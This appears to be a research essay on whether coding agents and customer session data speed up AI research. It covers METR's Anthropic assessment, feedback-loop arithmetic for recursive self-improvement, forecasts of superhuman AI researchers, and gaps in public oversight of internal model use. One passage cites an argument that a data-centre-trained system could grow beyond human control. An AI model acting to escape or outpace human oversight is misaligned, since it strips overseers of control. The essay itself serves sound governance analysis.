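It is hard to say how much Grok 4.5 learned from the customers, because it may have learned more from the models in those sessions. The live updates to Composer probably contributed even less, since Composer 2 and 2.5 didn't inherit their predecessors' updates. So the merger makes the second claim possible, mainly through stored sessions, but no one has published a measurement of the effect's size.

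Use of coding tools can speed up AI research most directly at Anthropic and OpenAI, because the agents they sell and the agents their researchers use come from the same families of models. Anything that Anthropic's models learn from individual subscribers' Claude Code sessions can help its own researchers without passing between companies.

However, these laboratories need outside users least. Their staff can work with a new model before customers get it, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, so customers' reactions to the released model can only help a later one. Another million customer sessions about online shops may add little to what the staff's own sessions provide.

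The best reply is that customers' sessions are much more varied than researchers'. A few thousand researchers at one company have similar tools and habits, and an agent trained only on their work might perform poorly on an unfamiliar codebase. Researchers sometimes need to use unfamiliar code, so this variety could help. But a laboratory can also get variety from public code and constructed tasks.

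### Faster research from better coding

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI assistance speeds up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice the old rate. Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, staffing data, the computing power used for training, and the performance of released and unreleased models. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

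If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, derives the same figure from METR's work.

A speedup of this size in overall progress implies a much larger one for the researchers. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power. Suppose each normally supplies half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double:

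0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the pace of software research is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling the pace with the same computing power would therefore take nine times as much labour.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this reasoning to estimate that AI is multiplying researchers' labour by about 4 to 9. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12.

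Faster coding alone probably could not produce gains this large. By the speed-limit formula, even instant coding would make researchers four times as productive only if coding had been 75% of their work, and ten times as productive only if it had been 90%. So if Cotra's estimate is roughly right, either researchers used to spend most of their time on code, or AI now also helps a great deal with designing experiments and analysing results. Training a model on how customers use a code editor improves it much less at those two tasks than at coding.

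Coding could still matter a lot. Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's merged code implies that coding agents alone at least double a researcher's output. In the simple model above, doubling labour makes software research about 1.41 times as fast and overall progress about 21% faster. Users' reactions would account for only part of that 21%, since most of the agents' coding ability came from elsewhere.

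There are good reasons to doubt the larger figures. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Also, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Much of the work coding agents do at a laboratory isn't research. The Decoder describes more than 800 fixes that Claude delivered in April 2026, which cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the service more reliable but probably did little to improve the next model.

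Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, makes a related objection. Lambert expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of GPUs together. Lambert thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the resulting models "dramatically different in nature", and expects good ideas to become more valuable as good engineering becomes easier to obtain.

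The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research needs fewer deep ideas than this suggests. He compares it with mathematics, where an AI system recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 88 hours. Critics reply that AI still can't ask profound new mathematical questions, but Patel answers that an AI laboratory mostly doesn't need it to. It needs to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and it can measure both. An agent that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress.

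Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are less optimistic about such agents in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is the two rejected papers described earlier. The AI as Normal Technology essay on those papers expresses doubt that optimising verifiable measures will lead to explosive progress.

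Both sides can be right about the third claim. Better coding speeds up AI research wherever researchers can tell from a number whether an experiment worked, as they can in efficiency research, a large and valuable field. It helps much less where they have to interpret the results.

### The feedback arithmetic

The fourth claim is that faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. Suppose that each improvement in a laboratory's model leads to another that is g times as large. If g is 0.3, a 10% improvement leads to one of 3%, then one of 0.9%, and so on.

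Everything after the first improvement is a copy of the whole series, scaled by g. The total T, in percentage points, is therefore 10 + gT, which gives

T = 10 / (1 − g)

| g | First four improvements (%) | Total after four | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10, 3, 0.9, 0.3 | 14.2 | about 14 |
| 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | 29.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 53.7 | no limit |

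These values of g are illustrations, not estimates, and the sums ignore compounding. If g is below 1, the feedback increases the first gain and then fades. If g is 1 or more, the improvements continue without further outside push.

The length of each round also matters. With g = 0.8, the first 45 of the eventual 50 points take 11 rounds. That is almost four years if each round takes four months, and less than a year if each takes one month.

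In practice, g would also change from round to round. It would fall as the easy discoveries ran out and might rise as agents took over more of the research. An intelligence explosion requires g to stay at 1 or above for many rounds.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages that a laboratory could measure separately. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Davidson, who works at Forethought, measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

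Suppose a model that is 10% better supplies 15% more labour. Because the number of chips stays the same, this adds only 7.5% to the total effort, which makes the next model 6% better. The three ratios are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and g is their product, 0.6. An initial 10% gain would eventually grow to 25%. If a shortage of chips lowered the middle ratio to 0.3, g would be 0.36 and the gain would grow to only about 16%.

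To estimate the first ratio, a laboratory could give researchers an older and a newer model for similar tasks and compare how much they get done. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) already prefer a measure of this kind for forecasting when AI will automate coding. They look at how much faster AI makes the software engineers at leading companies. For the second ratio, the laboratory could give some teams more agents and others more chips, and see which produces more useful improvements. For the third, it would need to track how much capability rises for a given amount of research effort when training compute stays fixed.

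How long a high g could last also depends on a few other quantities. Davidson and Houlden's model of an intelligence explosion includes two of them, the diminishing returns from adding more researchers in parallel and the distance to the limits of what better software can achieve.

METR's estimate shows that research got faster while Anthropic's computing power was also growing. That could happen with g well below 1, so the estimate doesn't determine g. Davidson takes it as strong evidence that the first stage, from capability to labour, is more powerful than expected, but as only weak evidence about the second. A near-doubling of the pace rules out the most pessimistic views about shortages of computing power, though those shortages could still become serious later. The third stage looks somewhat stronger than before, because some of the recent progress came from research becoming more productive,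 for example through reinforcement learning.

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI as Normal Technology warns that some bottlenecks are hard to see until they start to hold up progress. For instance, few people recognised how important good reinforcement learning environments were until laboratories needed them to improve models' reasoning.

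### The part of the feedback that needs outside users

Part of g comes from a laboratory's own use of its agents and from simulated tasks. Outside users would add to g only if each new model learned something from them that improved research and that the laboratory couldn't have learned without them.

Even a small contribution from them could matter if the loop is already close to sustaining itself. Suppose that they add 0.05 to g. If the laboratory's own part is 0.5, the final gain rises from 20% to about 22%, but if it is 0.9, the final gain doubles from 100% to 200%.

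There is reason to expect users to contribute less to improving models as research speeds up. Users can react to a model only after its release, which safety tests may delay by weeks. If a laboratory can build a better model in that time, their reactions will come too late to help train it. Users will also have less to correct as agents get better, and they may be unable to see the mistakes that remain.

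Customer data could also provide a one-time improvement without raising g. If it improved a research agent by 2% and the laboratory's own g were 0.8, the final gain would be 10%. A single large collection of stored sessions, like the one used for Grok 4.5, is more like this one-time improvement than a continuing cycle.

Patel's work on pretraining suggests that laboratories can find much of what they need without users. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a comparison of public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, done with the Princeton student Jerry Han. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures. Data improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it better and to generate synthetic data, both of which machine learning researchers can do on their own. The comparison didn't cover private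 records of coding sessions, so those records might still be worth more than public data.

Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, goes further in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), explaining why even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling it. If so, a loop without customers could reach superintelligence.

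The comparison suggested earlier, between a model trained with customers' sessions and one trained without them, could measure how much users contribute if similar teams did research with each model for several months. Repeating the test with the next model would show whether the benefit recurs.

The argument so far leaves out money. Customers pay for coding tools, and the company can spend the profits, or the investment its growth attracts, on chips. This funding doesn't depend on training on customers' sessions, and it probably does more for AI research than that training does, although no source here measures its effect.

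### What the main forecasts imply for coding tools

Forecasters disagree about how far AI research can go without more chips and more real-world data. The consequences for coding tools mostly have to be inferred from their answers, since they weren't writing about online learning from users.

Forethought argues that if AI automates AI research, the resulting feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Among the ways AI already helps, it lists writing code, analysing papers and generating training data, none of which requires customers. On this view, a coding agent matters because a laboratory's own researchers use it, and a company outside the laboratories that makes a code editor has little effect on the pace of AI research.

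The AI Futures Project expects this loop to advance very quickly. Everyone who wrote its update now thinks that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The METR assessment influenced the new forecast most, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated also leads to late 2027. If they are right, users have about a year left in which they could teach coding tools anything that matters for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%.

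Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on broad automation, expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave an updated view in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He defines a "software-only singularity" as a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, not counting synthetic data. He puts the chance of one within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

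If real-world data turns out to be a limit, records of people at work are one of the few ways to get more of it, and a company with millions of users has an advantage that simulation can't replace. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would also leave time for many rounds of learning from customers. Users of coding tools matter most on this view, though their data would still have to be relevant to AI research.

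Patel has held both kinds of view. For a year and a half, Patel has argued that models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities. A human colleague remembers last week's mistake and understands the project better each month. Real-time RL provides only a little of this kind of learning, because it adjusts one shared model to the average reactions of many users, so a programmer who corrects Composer can't expect the correction to carry over to the next day.

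Patel still thinks this weakness is real but now expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI can do research on verifiable measures without first learning other jobs. Automated researchers could then find better ways for AI to learn. If that is right, automated research will come first and will then enable coding tools to learn well from their users.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities do. If so, coding tools would help most in organisations that change how they plan and check their work. This applies to AI laboratories too. In August, the median researcher at OpenAI used less than a tenth as much AI as the heaviest users did, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that only a few people there were comfortable managing many agents. The gap between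 verifiable and open-ended tasks would also make good human corrections of open-ended work especially valuable, but the earlier evidence on users' reactions to coding tools shows that few users supply them.

### Public oversight of internal use

If the feedback depends mostly on internal use, oversight that begins when a company releases a model comes too late, because an agent can help build its successor for months before its own release. Limits on training with customers' sessions would protect their privacy but would probably do little to slow AI research. Overseers would need to know how much research the agents do, how fast the models are improving and how much of that improvement is due to AI.

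Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra explains that the company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's part in the research is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that the company has probably already met it.

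Anthropic's public statements have been less informative than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

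A reader of the public version couldn't tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. Publishing the estimate and its range would be more useful than saying only whether it is above or below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

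However, fuller disclosure of exactly how agents speed up research could help competitors do the same. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but only with Anthropic's consent.

Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for the laboratories' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Auditors with a legal right of access could examine the confidential evidence without publishing it.

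Some of the evidence is probably safe to publish. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks companies for data on their algorithmic progress so that outsiders can judge whether the loop could sustain itself. Some improvements help little in small models and a lot in large ones, so their apparent benefit depends partly on growth in computing power. An auditor who didn't separate the gains from software and computing power could overestimate how much progress software alone would produce.

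For a company like SpaceX, an auditor should also ask whether customers' sessions train the models that its researchers use, and whether removing those sessions affects the research. A code editor company that trains only a completion model doesn't need this kind of oversight, however many users it has, but a laboratory that sells no coding tools could still need it.
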